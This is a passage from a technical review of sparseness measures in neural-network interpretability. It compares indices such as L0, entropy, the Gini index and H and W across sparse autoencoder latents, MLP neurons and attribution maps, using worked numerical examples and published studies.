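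Raw units and latents can be compared fairly here because both vectors list changes in the same logits. The latents' effects are much more concentrated than those of single channels, which are hardly more concentrated than random numbers. "Sparse" is still relative, since 10% of GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens per position.

One can also count how many atoms a task needs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They ranked units by their estimated influence on the choice, kept the top ones and fixed all others at their average activity. Keeping a good set preserves the model's preference for the right verb, and removing the set destroys that preference.

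The count for neurons depended heavily on where in the network Arora and colleagues measured them. An MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, first calculates its neurons' activations and then mixes them into an output. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the outputs. Using the activations instead made the sets about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. No similar function acts on each value of the output.

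SAEs still needed somewhat fewer units than neurons did until Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated influence. The new method closed the gap, with about 200 neurons giving almost perfect results. They conclude that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Their count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. In the SAE set, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct can also count as a unit.

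A small set of neurons can still be hard to understand. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, automatic tracing found 257 influential neurons, and Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 that had particularly meaningful descriptions. They list the number of neurons as a remaining problem for human readers.

Direct ratings still favour SAEs in another model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, compared random samples of the model's MLP neurons and SAE latents, and found that the latents were significantly more interpretable and responded more specifically to the concept in question. This is compatible with the finding about how many units a task needs, because the ratings measure how clear each unit is.

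### Choosing an index for atoms

No published study appears to score the same explanation atoms with both H and W. For single atoms in one layer, the two indices would give the same ranking because the vectors have the same length. Such a study would be useful for averages over many atoms and for layers of different widths, as in the comparison of ResNet50 and VGG16. For scores across the atoms of a code, the main problem is that methods differ in more than sparseness.

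**Number of atoms.** Dictionaries can have very different sizes. If 32 latents are active at equal strength for each input, the graded indices rise as the dictionary grows:

| Latents in the dictionary | L0 | Effective number | H | W | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 0.926 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| 32,768 | 32 | 32 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

H, W and the Gini index are suitable for measuring what share of the dictionary an input activates. Someone reading an explanation cares more about how many atoms it contains, which L0 or the effective number measures better.

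The extra latents in a larger dictionary may be dead, meaning that they never fire. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents in SAEs trained without countermeasures, but only 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and used two countermeasures. If 90% of the 4,096 latents in the table are dead, removing them lowers H from 0.926 to 0.758 and W from 0.992 to 0.922, although the code has not changed. L0 and the effective number stay at 32. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data, accordingly reports L0 and the number of dead latents separately.

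A count of dead latents excludes latents that fire but contribute almost nothing. In an extreme example from *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), about 2.5% of an SAE's latents account for nearly all of the activation magnitude. The Gini index of the latents' total activities would reveal this concentration, with a value of at least about 0.97. The average L0 could still look normal, because it does not depend on which latents are active or how strongly.

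H can also help prevent dead latents during training. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, used the density penalty described earlier because shrinkage from an L1 penalty can leave latents dead. Their printed formula rescales each latent's score by the number of latents. It should use the number of tokens in the batch, because otherwise the score can fall outside the range 0 to 1.

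Principal components have positive and negative coefficients, while non-negative matrix factorization and most SAEs don't allow negative ones. A signed code can be made non-negative without changing its content by replacing each atom with a positive and a negative version. For example, the coefficients [3, −2] become [3, 0, 0, 2].

| Code | L0 | Effective number | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, −2] | 2 | 1.92 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
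| [3, 0, 0, 2] | 2 | 1.92 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

H and W rise steeply only because the second form has more elements that can be zero, so L0 and the effective number are safer for comparing signed and unsigned codes.

The signs of an atom's weights over neurons also matter. An SAE's directions can contain negative weights, which is one reason Colin and colleagues preferred non-negative factorization for activations that cannot be negative. Random signed weights have a much lower H than random weights after ReLU, so a higher H for the non-negative elements could result from the constraint rather than from closer alignment with neurons. Each method therefore needs a baseline with the same sign constraint.

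When unused atoms are not exactly zero, L0 again needs a threshold, such as the small constant used in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) tested L0 on artificial activations made from a known number of features. L0 overestimated that number when computed on coefficients recovered by sparse coding.

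Deng and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores overall scale, changes smoothly and equals about k when k features are fully active. They obtained better estimates by dividing L1 by the largest coefficient, at least up to about 20 active features. The effective number, which they did not test, also has all three properties and depends less on a single extreme value. For ten coefficients of 1 and one of 10, L0 is 11, the effective number is 3.6 and L1 divided by the largest value is 2.

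L0 can also hide large differences between dense codes. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, compared three ways of finding dictionary elements in image-recognition networks. The sparsity scores were 0.00 for principal components, 0.44 to 0.68 for non-negative matrix factorization, and 0.95 for K-means, which assigns each image to a single element. These values only make sense as the share of coefficients that are zero, although the paper defines the score as the share that are non-zero.

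By L0, principal components are almost as dense as a code can be, because almost none of their coefficients is exactly zero. Yet they had the highest population sparseness in Willmore and Tolhurst's 2001 comparison, which used different data. A few of their coefficients can be much larger than the rest, and H or W would reflect this difference in size, which L0 ignores.

The Gini index is a good choice when the small coefficients are real and the analyst wants them to count, but its result depends on which values are included. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies it only to the top k of a latent's scores over the vocabulary. If a latent promotes exactly ten tokens, all equally, the Gini index is 0 over the top ten but almost 1 over the whole vocabulary. The restricted version measures how uneven the strongest effects are, not how few tokens the latent affects.

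The same study also calculates entropy after turning the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Unlike H, W and Gini, this entropy depends on scale. Doubling the scores [1, 0] to [2, 0] lowers it from 0.58 to 0.37, so a latent can look more focused just because its scores are larger.

Strength also affects which atoms an analyst looks at. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on handwritten digits and displayed the top atoms of each. In their own SAE, which selects atoms one after another, the most frequently active atoms looked like pen strokes, while those with the highest average activation looked like whole digits. The other SAEs showed little difference between the two rankings. A per-atom score that ignores scale, such as H, can't distinguish common weak atoms from strong ones.

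### Is a sparser code better?

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls average L0 the most direct measure of sparsity for an SAE. Researchers usually plot it against reconstruction error and prefer the SAE with the lower error at the same L0. This assumes that, among equally accurate codes, those with fewer active latents are better.

Gao and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this assumption fails at the extreme. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input can give every possible activation vector its own latent and reconstruct each one perfectly. L0 and H are then both 1 and the error is 0, but the code is a lookup table that doesn't capture what different inputs have in common.

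The problem also occurs at ordinary widths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that an SAE with too few active latents learns mixtures of features. To see why, suppose two features of strength 1 point in perpendicular directions and the SAE may use only one latent per input. The features occur together in 60% of inputs, and one of them occurs alone in the rest.

- With one latent for each feature, the SAE misses a whole feature whenever both occur. The squared error is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.6.
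- With a latent halfway between the features, the SAE reconstructs the pair perfectly. When one feature occurs alone, the error is 0.5, so the average is 0.2.

Training to reduce error therefore favours the mixture, even though the separate latents describe the data correctly. If two features tend to exclude each other, the same training gives each latent a negative component of the other feature.

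Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this with artificial data built from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, but the squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. A researcher who plotted L0 against error would therefore reject the correct dictionary. In a smaller test, they started an SAE at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the true 2, and training moved it away from that solution.

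Too many active latents also caused mixing, but with an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct. An SAE whose L0 gradually fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a real language model. Latents that contain components of the same features point in more similar directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the absolute cosine similarity averaged over all pairs of latents. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0.

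Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 tasks that test whether a few latents can identify a known concept peaked at an L0 near 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most publicly available SAEs are too sparse.

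W would be a poor way to monitor this setting. For 32,768 latents with equal activity among the active ones, halving L0 from 200 to 100 raises W only from 0.994 to 0.997, while H rises from 0.927 to 0.950. L0 measures the difference directly.

The value of 200 comes from two small models and one dictionary size, and in one layer of Gemma the similarity curve was almost flat over a wide range, so 200 is not a general target. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the curve mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

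Gao and colleagues likewise found no setting best for every purpose. SAEs with fewer active latents were easier to explain by simple token patterns. Allowing more active latents made each latent's effects on the output sparser and, up to a point, improved the detection of known concepts. These trends no longer held at 512 active latents, close to the layer's 768 dimensions.

Sparser weights do not guarantee clearer atoms either. In the study by Colin and colleagues, ResNet50's dictionary elements had a lower H than VGG16's, but participants recognised ResNet50's patterns more often. A comparison of only two networks is not evidence that dense weights help, but it is a counterexample to the assumption that H can substitute for asking people.

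## Comparing attribution maps

An attribution map explains one output of a network by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it, whereas explanation atoms describe what happens inside the network. The features can be pixels, words or the columns of a table. The map is a vector with one score per feature, so a sparseness index can measure how concentrated the scores are.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, give the example of a model that approves or rejects loans. Customers and regulators want a simple reason for each decision, and a short explanation is only possible if few features have large attribution scores. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, add that people can't process much information at once.

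These are reasons to expect sparse maps to be easier to read, but they are not evidence from readers. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vehicle AI, nevertheless equates a higher Gini index with a more "human-friendly" map and notes that such measures need no human validation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) is more careful and warns that entropy may not match how people think of complexity. The human tests of dictionary elements also suggest caution, because people did better with the network whose elements had the lower H.

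### The indices in use

Chalasani and colleagues calculate the Gini index of the scores' magnitudes. Bhatt and colleagues first turn the magnitudes into shares of their total, pᵢ = |sᵢ| / Σ|sⱼ|, and then calculate the entropy of the shares:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when one feature has the whole score and ln n when all n features have equal scores, so lower entropy means a sparser map. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of features, and n·a is the corresponding number for W.

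Other authors count features. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) counts the non-zero scores. It also defines "effective complexity" as the smallest number of top-ranked features that must keep their values for the model's expected loss to stay within a chosen tolerance. Unlike the other indices here, effective complexity requires running the model. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, use the share of scores with a magnitude of at least 0.1.

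*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) measures sparseness by dividing the largest score by the mean score. For non-negative scores, this ratio runs from 1 for a uniform map to n for a map with one non-zero score, where n is the number of scores. Because the numerator is a single score, one faulty pixel can change the ratio greatly.

Common software favours the Gini index, which Quantus and Xplique both use for their "Sparseness" metric. Quantus also offers entropy, which it calls "Complexity", and effective complexity. None of these metrics is H or W. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists norms, threshold counts, entropy, the Gini index and compressed file size, but neither H nor W. An analyst who wants either index has to calculate it from the map's magnitudes.

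### Two maps that the indices rank differently

In a "spot" map of 10 by 10 pixels, one pixel scores 99 and the other 99 score 1 each. In a "patch" map of the same size, 40 pixels have equal nonzero scores and the rest score 0.

| Index | Spot | Patch | Sparser map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.49 | 0.60 | patch |
| Non-zero pixels | 100 | 40 | patch |
| Pixels above 10% of the maximum | 1 | 40 | spot |
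| Entropy | 2.99 | 3.69 | spot |
| W | 0.96 | 0.60 | spot |
| Maximum-to-mean ratio | 50 | 2.5 | spot |

The Gini index and entropy, the two most common choices, disagree about which map is sparser. The 99 weak pixels of the spot map hold half of its total score, and entropy gives them more influence than W does. The map has about 20 effective pixels by entropy and only 4 by n·a. Entropy still ranks the spot map as sparser than the patch.

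The choice of index can also change the result of a study. Dhaini and colleagues tested whether explanations of language models differ in quality between sentences about men and sentences about women. They used six attribution methods and five models, and ran each combination five times. On GECO, a dataset of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, the Gini index differed significantly between the genders in 70% of runs, but the threshold share did so in only 49.5%. On their dataset of stereotypes, the figures were 68% and 40%.

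The Gini differences could still be real despite the lower figures, because a threshold discards most of the information about size and can miss a small but consistent difference. The share of words that reach the threshold also depends on the length of the text. If the scores sum to 1 and a sentence has 20 equally important words, each word scores 0.05 and none reaches 0.1. Dhaini and colleagues therefore treat a share of zero as undesirable, although lower values are otherwise better.

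### Resolution, signs and scaling

Both example maps can be doubled in width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four. This leaves the Gini index, W and the maximum-to-mean ratio unchanged, but it quadruples the counts and raises entropy by ln 4, or 1.39. By entropy, the enlarged spot map (4.38) is denser than the original patch map (3.69), although enlarging the map did not change the explanation. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes the same dependence on size for tables, where the maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of columns.

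In *Explanation Space*, Rezaei and Liu (2024) explain classifiers of time series, such as engine noise or heartbeats. They express the same explanation over points in time or over frequencies, then look for the sparser version. Which version is sparser can depend on the measure. In one example from a dataset of electrical devices, entropy was 3.50 over time and 3.35 over frequency, and the lower entropy made frequency look sparser. Their own index, on which higher means sparser, gave the opposite order, with 0.80 for time and 0.40 for frequency.

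The vector over time was twice as long, which raises its maximum entropy by ln 2, or 0.69, more than the gap of 0.15. Subtracting each entropy from ln n removes the effect of length and gives an inequality measure that economists call the Theil index. By this measure, the time version is sparser.

Rezaei and Liu first apply min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest score and divides by the range, so that the scores Eᵢ run from 0 to 1. Their index is then

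(Σ(1 − Eᵢ) / (n − 1))^β, with β > 1.

For maps of equal length, this gives the same order as the maximum-to-mean ratio of the scaled scores.

Min-max scaling can determine how attribution maps rank in sparseness. It sets the 99 weak pixels of the spot map to zero, and that map then scores as sparser on every index in the table above. Dividing by the maximum, the default in Quantus, does not change the Gini index.

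Scaling can distort the comparison more when some scores are negative. In the next table, one word of a ten-word sentence supports the output with a score of 9, one opposes it with −3 and eight have no effect.

| Treatment | Values to score | Gini | Entropy | Non-zero | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitudes | 9, 3, eight 0s | 0.85 | 0.56 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 9, nine 0s | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
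| Min-max scaling of the signed scores | 1, 0, eight 0.25s | 0.30 | 2.02 | 9 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the opposing word appears irrelevant and the eight irrelevant words appear to matter. Taking magnitudes before any scaling avoids this. For colour images, Xplique averages each pixel's scores across the colour channels before it calculates the Gini index. If the scores still have their signs, 2, −1 and −1 average to 0, and an influential pixel appears irrelevant.

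Averaging whole maps can have the same effect or the opposite one. The combined map can be dense even if every method produced a sparse one. Bhatt and colleagues give an example in which two methods score two features as [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. Each map has an entropy of 0, but their average, [−0.5, 0.5], has an entropy of ln 2, the maximum for two features.

The input can also make a map sparse. The attribution method Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's difference from a baseline value by the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly 0. If 80% of an image is black, its map's Gini index is at least 0.80, even if the model uses all the other pixels equally. Chalasani and colleagues knew that images of handwritten digits score high for this reason, so they reported changes in the Gini index rather than its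 absolute value.

### Rankings in the LATEC comparison

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a comparison of 17 attribution and attention methods on images, 3D volumes and point clouds. It ranked the methods by 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness (whether a map reflects what the model uses), six for robustness to small changes, and three for complexity (the Gini index, entropy and effective complexity).

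For faithfulness and robustness, a method's rank depended greatly on the choice of metric. On images, it typically varied between metrics with a standard deviation of more than three places. Integrated Gradients, for example, ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth for faithfulness. The complexity metrics gave almost identical rankings, with a standard deviation of about half a place.

| Method, on images | Gini rank | Entropy rank | Effective complexity rank | Mean faithfulness rank |
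|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| GradCAM | 12 | 11 | 13 | 8.0 |
| Expected Gradients | 17 | 17 | 17 | 5.9 |

The indices agreed less on volumes than on images. Multiplying the input by its gradient ranked second by the Gini index and effective complexity but twelfth by entropy. Raw attention ranked second by entropy but eleventh and twelfth by the other two. The agreement on images therefore doesn't establish that the indices are interchangeable.

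Klein and colleagues are suspicious of the agreement on images. GradCAM calculates a coarse map in a late layer and enlarges it to the size of the image, which produces smooth, localised regions. They find these maps less noisy than many of the maps that scored better on the metrics. They point out that all three metrics treat each pixel independently, which favours methods that highlight the fewest individual pixels. They suggest that this worked on the small images for which researchers introduced the metrics but fails at higher resolutions, and they recommend either new metrics or user studies.

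### A patch or scattered dots

Suppose four pixels of a 10 by 10 map have equal scores and the rest have 0. Whether the four pixels form a 2 by 2 block or sit in the four corners, the Gini index and W are 0.96, entropy is 1.39 and the count is 4, because none of these indices uses position.

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, published in March 2026, propose an index that does. It works as follows:

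1. Take the magnitudes and keep the top 20% of pixels.
2. Connect these pixels by the shortest possible tree of straight lines. Cohesion is the number of pixels divided by the tree's length.
3. Draw the smallest convex outline around the pixels. Spread is 1 divided by the square root of the enclosed area, so it is higher for a smaller area.
4. Multiply cohesion by spread and by a constant that depends on the image size.

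If we treat the four pixels as selected, the block has a tree length of 3 and an outline area of 1. For the corners, the length is 27 and the area is 81. The product of cohesion and spread is 1.33 for the block and 0.016 for the corners.

Mesgari and colleagues scored several attribution methods on 250 photographs, using three image-recognition networks. On ResNet34, GradCAM had a mean compactness of 265 and Integrated Gradients had 116. GradCAM also scored highest on VGG-16, with 198 against 118. This reverses their order in LATEC, where Integrated Gradients was far less "complex" than GradCAM. The datasets and most of the networks differ, but the main reason is probably that connected regions score better on compactness, while isolated pixels score better on the older metrics.

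The reported components support this explanation. In a 224 by 224 image, the top 20% is about 10,035 pixels, and a tree connecting them must be at least 10,034 pixel widths long. On ResNet34, the average tree length was 10,052 for GradCAM and 12,463 for Integrated Gradients, so GradCAM's pixels were almost all adjacent. The index's printed formula gives about 1.16 for Integrated Gradients, so the published scores seem to include an extra factor of 100.

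Compactness correlated positively with the Gini index (up to 0.85) and negatively with entropy and effective complexity. Noisy maps tend to be both evenly spread and scattered, so indices that ignore position still capture part of the difference in compactness. To show what these indices miss, Mesgari and colleagues present two maps with effective complexities of 50,172 and 50,176 but compactness scores of 160.58 and 124.94. This pair is weaker evidence than it looks because the images have 50,176 pixels, so effective complexity was at or near its maximum for both maps and could hardly have separated any two such maps.

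Because the new index always keeps 20% of the pixels, it can't distinguish a map with one dominant pixel from one in which all the selected pixels matter equally. It therefore supplements the Gini index or W but can't replace them.

The compactness index also favours blobs, as Mesgari and colleagues acknowledge. They tested a version of LRP that spreads the scores evenly over larger areas as the user flattens more of the network's early layers. Compactness peaked at 308 with ten flattened layers, but they thought the map with about one flattened layer looked best. They ran no user study, so their claim that the index distinguishes maps that people find legible rests on their own judgement.

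### Why a sparse map can be wrong

According to Xplique's documentation, "Sparseness" needs neither the model nor its targets. An index calculated only from the map can't measure whether the map is accurate. For example, shuffling the scores among the pixels puts them in the wrong places but doesn't change the map's Gini index.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a separate requirement. They set a group of features to baseline values and record how much the output changes. Faithfulness is the correlation between this change and the sum of the group's scores, taken over many groups of the same size.

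A model with four inputs adds three times the first to the second and ignores the other two. Each input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Replacing the inputs with the baseline one at a time lowers the output by 3, 1, 0 and 0.

| Map | W | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 0, 0] | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| [0, 0, 1, 3] | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| [1, 0, 0, 0] | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| [0, 0, 0, 1] | 0.75 | −0.47 |

The correct map is not the sparsest. Dropping the second input makes the map simpler and only slightly less faithful, which may be worthwhile for a reader. The last map is just as simple but lacks that justification.

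In LATEC's image results, sparser maps were not generally more faithful. The correlation between mean complexity rank and mean faithfulness rank across the 17 methods was only about 0.02. LRP produced the sparsest maps but was among the least faithful methods, which Klein and colleagues attribute to its tendency to pick a very small set of pixels and leave out important ones. Expected Gradients produced the least sparse maps and was one of the most faithful methods.

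A sparser map is more informative when it results from a change in the model than when it results from switching attribution methods, which leaves the model unchanged. Chalasani and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to make it fail. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57%. An L1 penalty on the weights raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51%. A possible reason comes from their analysis of one-layer networks, where adversarial training shrinks the weights of features that are only weakly related to the answer. In such a network, the map is sparser because the model relies on fewer features.

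Several studies report both sparseness and faithfulness. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of pixels that act together, gives the Gini index alongside faithfulness. Rezaei and Liu report sparseness only for results that pass a faithfulness test. They replace all features with non-negligible scores by a default value, and the predicted class must change for at least half of the inputs. This excludes most results for LIME, which often selected just a few features. On recordings of engine noise, removing the features that LIME selected over time changed only 6% of a ResNet's predictions.

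The 50% limit is less strict when there are only two classes, as in the engine recordings. There, seven of the nine methods changed 51% or 52% of the ResNet's predictions over time. The network would produce the same figure if it assigned every masked recording to one class, whichever features the method had chosen. The test also favours dense maps, because they remove more of the input. Masking an equal number of randomly chosen features would control for both problems. A faithful map should change clearly more predictions than the random choice.
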